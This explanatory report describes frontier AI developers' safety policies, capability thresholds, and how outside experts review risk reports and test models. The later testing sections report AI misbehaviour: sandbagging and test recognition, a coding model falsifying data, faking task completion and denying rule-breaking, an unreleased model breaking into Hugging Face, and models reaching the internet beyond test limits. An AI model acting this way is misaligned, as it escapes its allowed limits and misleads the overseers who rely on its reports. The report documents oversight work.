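# External review and security safeguards in frontier AI developers' safety policies

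## What frontier safety policies are and which documents contain them

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the policies most often cover AI help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, applies to risks on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

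Under a frontier safety policy, a developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests its models to see how near they are to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have those safeguards working before it releases the model, uses it in-house or continues training it, depending on the policy and the threshold.

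### Origins

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment to publish policies of this kind, and four more have joined them since. OpenAI (2025) presented its framework as progress on this commitment in a report for the next summit, in Paris. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These seven all set capability thresholds and promise to protect their models from theft. METR found conditions for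 halting a model's development in eight of the twelve policies, but not in Amazon's or xAI's.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's rules on hacking are a useful example because the company has had to apply them. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each danger it tracks. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. For a Critical model, the 2025 text also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards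 would be good enough.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may be near a threshold. If those leave doubt, it can order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff compile the findings in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.

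In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections.

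Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google makes a similar admission about its own assessments in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Part of its response is to set an "alert threshold" slightly before each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches the level itself. In April 2026 Google also added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

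Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Its earlier policies defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. The version in force since February 2026, a disputed rewrite, replaces those lists for future models with a table of four thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in one column what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and in another what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two columns can differ widely. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, which ranks protections by the strength of the attacker they should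 stop. Anthropic will not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally because, it argues, a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful ones.

### What the five safeguards are for

These documents refer throughout to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to the copy, because they run on the developer's own servers.

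A second distinction is between external and internal deployment. Google defines external deployment as release to anyone outside the company, from a few trusted testers to the general public, and internal deployment as release to its own employees. It treats some internal uses as high-risk, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. A model can do damage without being released to customers. Anthropic worries about systems inside AI companies that could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The policies cover internal use unevenly. Google requires a review of safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For risks from automated research and from models acting against their developers' intentions, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal deployment.

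Much of a model's safety comes from training it to refuse harmful requests. The five safeguards here operate outside the model, and each addresses a different failure.

Outside scrutiny guards against false reassurance, because a developer that tests its own model and judges the results has a financial interest in the outcome and may also be wrong. In external review, outside experts judge the reasoning and evidence in the developer's risk report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. In external testing, they run their own tests on the model or its safeguards. Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how tests can mislead, for example because a model may only pretend to share its trainers' aims, and who do not depend entirely on AI companies for their income.

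Governments are responsible for public safety but may not know about a danger unless the company that discovers it tells them. Google aims to inform the authorities if one of its models reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated material risk to the public. Companies also need information from governments. OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a developer cannot properly assess that risk by itself.

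Developers control who may use a model to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. But the same knowledge often serves legitimate work, since a security engineer looking for flaws to repair asks much the same questions as an intruder. The usual compromise is trusted access, in which the developer vets certain users and gives them a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot have. OpenAI's list of possible measures includes identity checks, limits on how much each user can do, and release to gradually wider groups.

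Developers protect model weights to prevent theft, which would defeat most of the other safeguards at once. This protection also has to stop people from changing the weights without taking them. Google adds the case in which the model copies itself out of the company's systems.

Incident response should ensure that when something goes wrong, the company notices and contains it quickly and people outside the company hear of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's plan, which is to spot a possible incident, rate its severity, contain it, find the root cause, and work out whether the law requires a report. The most serious events, such as the theft of weights or the loss of control over a model, are called critical safety incidents.

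### The current documents

| Company | Document | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | In effect since 8 July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | No number | 28 May 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list in December 2025 |
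| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list in December 2025 |

Frontier safety policies go out of date quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies* in mid-November 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI may well have revised their policies since METR compiled its list.

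OpenAI's main policy is the oldest of the dated ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the framework, most of which goes back to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The finding about Astra prompted the rewrite, as did a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra appears to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI has since published parts of its newer thinking, but does not seem to have released a finished replacement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing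 any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is a compliance framework, which a developer publishes to meet legal requirements. It addresses California's and the European Union's rules on frontier AI. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two documents overlap, but the compliance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, whereas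 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a release. Anthropic also addresses its legal obligations in separate compliance frameworks.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They then send the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body. Normally neither has to approve it, but both must if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an external review, and Anthropic needs the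 Trust's consent to the choice of reviewers.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, which the full board can reverse. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff beneath this structure. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

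Google's framework leaves the judgement that a risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function". Its governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but does not identify the people or committee who make the final decision.

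## How outside experts review a company's risk report

The executives who decide whether to release a model rely largely on a risk assessment written by their own staff. Anthropic calls its version a Risk Report and publishes most of it. Section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how outsiders check the report. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments several times since 2025. Anthropic arranged those reviews voluntarily, because the conditions that would require one had not been met.

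### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released. The report also covers any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either by automating research or through misalignment (roughly, acting against its developers' intentions). Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. Each report describes the company's situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

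For each danger, Anthropic has to explain how the harm could happen, what its tests found, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It must also say whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any cases where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described. The risk report therefore covers more than the system card Anthropic publishes with each new model, which deals mainly with the model itself.

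The first risk report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), ran to about 100 pages and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

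Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

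### When Anthropic must hold a review

Anthropic must complete a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". It must also complete one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to AI doing the research.

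Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. The current or expected rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, so that progress looks likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

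Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, their combined gain is ninefold. A developer progressing at double that rate would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress. Anthropic explained the difference in April 2026, after readers found the original wording ambiguous.

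In July Anthropic settled another hard case, in which progress slows for reasons unrelated to AI but AI tools make up the loss and keep the overall rate steady. Anthropic would not regard the threshold as crossed, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without the tools, because the two effects could go on cancelling each other out. The company admits that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of AI systems rapidly improving themselves, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

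A risk report is "significantly redacted" if the redactions remove information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important in assessing the overall risk, and leave someone who has only the public version unable to assess meaningfully whether they agree with Anthropic. The policy leaves this decision to "the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT", so any one of them can apparently make it. The LTBT therefore has a say on redactions, but the policy gives it no similar say on whether a model is highly capable.

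Under these definitions, if a model falls short of the research threshold, section 3.6 does not require a review, however heavily Anthropic redacts the published report. Only that threshold counts, so this is true even if the model could be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons.

If a model does cross the threshold and Anthropic publishes the report in full, section 3.6 again requires no review, presumably because any expert can then read the report and criticise it. But for models at this threshold, the policy's table of planned safeguards lists Risk Reports "subject to external review", with no exception for unredacted ones. A footnote describes the column containing this entry as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so section 3.6 probably prevails.

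If the Trust requests a review, Anthropic must hold one regardless of what the model can do or how little of the report Anthropic has redacted. The Trust can ask for a review of the whole report or only some sections. It can also choose a private review, in which case the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

### Rules for reviewers

Under the policy, reviewers need significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the work and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals and their superiors must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, such as a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home. Anthropic must get the Trust's consent to its choice of reviewer and must also consult the board.

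The review starts late in the process. Anthropic must share the Risk Report with the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. If the reviewers use all the time available, their review will appear more than five weeks after the executives made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

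Reviewers see much more than the public does. Anthropic can withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, such as its right to treat information as confidential. It cannot withhold material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide the sections among several reviewers by expertise, but at least one reviewer must see each section. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions.

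The reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Without revealing the redacted material, they must also describe the general nature and extent of the redactions and say whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are sound and whether the company has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's. If redacted material matters to one of their disagreements with Anthropic, they should say so.

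Anthropic asks reviewers to present their findings in a public written report. They may not disclose confidential information, such as the design, cost or size of a model. Otherwise the policy lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

The practice began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for obligations that the Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. The report argued that the Claude models in use that summer were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR. The company shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage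 Risk Report* (2025). METR thought the exercise came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted to see. But it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic next wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. It had promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was having more difficulty showing that its models remained below the research threshold then in force. METR received the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places.

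Anthropic sent METR a revised text on 3 March, and METR reviewed it again. METR published both reviews on 12 March, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). It promised a further update if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can use the two reviews to see what Anthropic's text looked like before METR commented on it.

### METR's review of the research-automation section

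METR then reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. The section is only about five pages long, but its subject determines whether a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April, METR received an unpublished supplement from Anthropic. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the questions from a staff survey, and details of how the company had followed up with respondents. In correspondence, Anthropic also described mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes and gave more information about how staff used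 it. METR also drew on what it had learned from the sabotage review and on its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. It used the survey because the model had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do.

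METR's most damaging objection is that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not by itself have supported a rating of "very low".

METR also doubted that people can answer such a question accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a new model could judge how much better it might perform with improved tools.

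The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", the higher level of safeguards that might apply if the model proved too capable. Staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether that level applied, and the key question, which was in a table, was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small number of participants minor problems.

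Five of the 16 employees surveyed had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and later said that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

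The correspondence also showed that Anthropic had miscounted one answer. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic believed this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the response as a no. METR said an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question directly. One answer in 16 makes little difference to the risk estimate, but nobody with only the public report could have found the mistake.

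Two further objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field, assuming that models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence on how well models perform in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Second, Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

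METR rated five of the section's claims. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information given | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
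| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its Risk Reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The unpublished material helped, but it was not enough without this outside evidence.

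It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that either included a "<1% chance" option or let respondents give their own percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic publish measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

According to an appendix, the review began on 6 March, when a small team at METR received the supplement and started discussing it with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two final versions on 27 April. The first version assessed the Risk Report as it stood. The second took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer, and so dropped one significant objection and one minor one. The ratings above come from the second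 version, but METR recommends the first to readers because it assesses the report that Anthropic published.

A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review for sensitive information before publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but it wants future agreements to let companies remove only confidential details. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

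### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next regular Risk Report, published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, would have been a good candidate for outside review. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that it did not plan to release and that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time.

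The Trust had not asked for a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked through the 186 pages in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should "at minimum" ask for one next time. No full external review of the August report seems to have appeared, though Anthropic may have arranged a partial or private one.

Anthropic also judged that the models did not meet the automatic trigger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that its research had sped up but had not yet doubled in speed. Model 2 came closer than its predecessors to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz says it scored 62.8% on a test of this ability, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress,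 though he suspects that the index understates the model. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still placed that model "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

In April, METR could rely on months of public use of Opus 4.6 and its own measurements to support a conclusion that Anthropic's evidence did not establish. An unreleased model like Model 2 has no record of public use, so its reviewers would need to test it themselves or depend much more heavily on what the company chose to show them.

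### How independent the reviews are

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and can change the definition. It has revised the research threshold twice since February, most recently a week before the August report's coverage date. Its reasons are plausible, and the July change clarified an unclear case, but the company is still interpreting a rule that determines when outsiders must check its work. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. The Trust's power to demand a review is the main check on Anthropic's discretion, but it works only if the Trust uses it.

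A company can also leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. METR found no redactions to comment on in the research-automation section, but the argument there relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey answers that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. The policy's definition of "significantly redacted" covers only information that redactions remove. Read literally, it would allow a report on a highly capable model to go without review if Anthropic never included the crucial evidence.

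Few organisations are likely to qualify as reviewers. People learn to test for dangerous abilities mainly by working with the few companies whose models have them, so those who know the most are likely to have ties to the industry. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports and also tests its models. It needs the company's cooperation for both, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, although its blunt verdict in April suggests that this did not soften its criticism.

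The veto is a more serious concern, because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a company has blocked. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, has stricter rules. It accepts no funding that depends on its results, controls its own analysis and writing, and shows developers its reports in advance only so they can identify confidential business information. Section 3.6 promises reviewers similar freedom, so a general veto like the one in METR's agreement would be hard to reconcile with a full review under the current policy.

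Even a scathing review would not stop Anthropic from releasing a model, because the reviewers have no vote and the executives have already made their decision by the time the reviewers receive the report. Reviewers can still persuade, and Anthropic intends their judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees. METR's April review seems to have had this kind of effect. It led METR to expect a corrected account of the survey but did not change the risk rating. The review also took 52 days after METR received the supplement, for five pages of text. A reviewer of a whole Risk Report would have 30 days, unless Anthropic divided the work. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

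Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that external review is an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. This is a fair reason to start small and to avoid giving untested reviewers a veto over releases. It is a much weaker reason for letting the company alone decide when a model is capable enough to need a review.

### Reviews at other companies

None of the other six companies appears to have a standing procedure as detailed as the one in section 3.6. The closest parallel is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from AI that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR says they gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more control over what it published, than in earlier projects of this kind. METR wrote its own account of the risks, whereas under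 Anthropic's procedure a reviewer responds to the company's account. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments like this one, but Microsoft, Amazon and xAI were not among the participants it thanked.

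## How outside testers examine models

External testers use a model themselves instead of reviewing what its developer has written about it, so they can find problems that the developer missed or left out of its report. Private testers include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. Government institutes also run tests under separate arrangements. How much any tester can conclude depends on what the developer provides.

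### What a tester needs

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testers who see only an early checkpoint may miss abilities that the model gains later, and testing only the final one doesn't show what the model was like earlier in training. OpenAI gave the testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

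Until recently, many outside tests covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using the model only internally. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

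Testers also need a version without safeguards, like the one OpenAI uses in its own tests, because a refusal does not show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that biology and hacking specialists tested GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. OpenAI normally gives testers a model meant for the public and provides deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation.

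Some GPT-5 testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps them spot sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. From the answer alone, sandbagging can look like a lack of ability. Apollo Research found evidence of it in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, along with strong signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

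Training records can show where such behaviour comes from. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what the user asked for. A tester with one checkpoint and no records would not see that trend.

Time limits weaken negative results in particular, because a tester who finds no dangerous ability in a week might have found one with more time. A lack of equipment can be just as limiting. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who reviewed the experiment but did not measure the risk independently.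 OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

Finally, a tester needs to be able to publish. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has released excerpts from these contracts. One treats the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research based on the publicly released version of a model, and ends most confidentiality after two years, though trade secrets stay protected. OpenAI therefore has the most control over findings about unreleased models, which may matter most to a decision about release. As with Anthropic's veto over METR's April review, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked anything.

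OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

### What the companies promise

None of the commitments from OpenAI and Google guarantees that outsiders will test any particular model.

| Document | What outsiders would do | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Test for dangerous abilities | "will", if OpenAI decides a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible" | Conditional |
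| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Try to defeat safeguards | "will", if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and good testers are available | Conditional |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Give the Safety Advisory Group an opinion on the evidence | "may opt to" | Optional |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Help assess risks or safeguards | "may solicit and obtain" | Optional |
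| Google Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Help guide Google's general approach | "where required or appropriate" | Conditional |
| Google Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Help analyse a model that reaches an alert threshold | "as needed" | At Google's discretion |

The two uses of "will" in OpenAI's main policy are the strongest wording in the table, but the company decides whether the condition has been met.

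OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, assigned staff to coordinate "third-party auditing" and safety drills. The 2025 section on outside participation omits the audit plan and covers only testing and expert opinions.

Anthropic's most detailed commitment to outside scrutiny covers its written reports, not tests of its models. It has made its promises about testing mainly in public pledges.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much stricter. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for the serious risks the code covers, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed for the same risk. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through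 a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's public summary of how it meets this code, but its section on external experts contains only the optional wording. The duty in the code still applies, but someone reading only OpenAI's document would not learn of it. The exception for a failed search could also matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. EU officials have held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

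### What recent tests found

In November 2025 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, for deception, sabotage and sandbagging. The model sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done. Apollo still concluded that it was probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it. Because this conclusion rests on the model's limited ability, it offers little reassurance about more capable successors.

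For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked biology experts to use a version that answers any request, however harmful. The experts made up their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This kind of test can show whether advice would be useful in practice, which a fixed set of questions may miss. However, the scores are expert opinions and do not measure what a novice could do.

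METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. All four participating companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. METR says the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise, but readers of the individual tests above have no comparable assurance.

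Deep access carries its own risks. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside partners had found its models reaching the public internet during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. The models had exceeded the tests' intended limits because of how the partners had set up the tests and how capable the models had become. Testers who need a model without safeguards therefore also need secure facilities, which raises costs and limits how many organisations can do the work.

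Outside findings can also contribute to public debate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how a November report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

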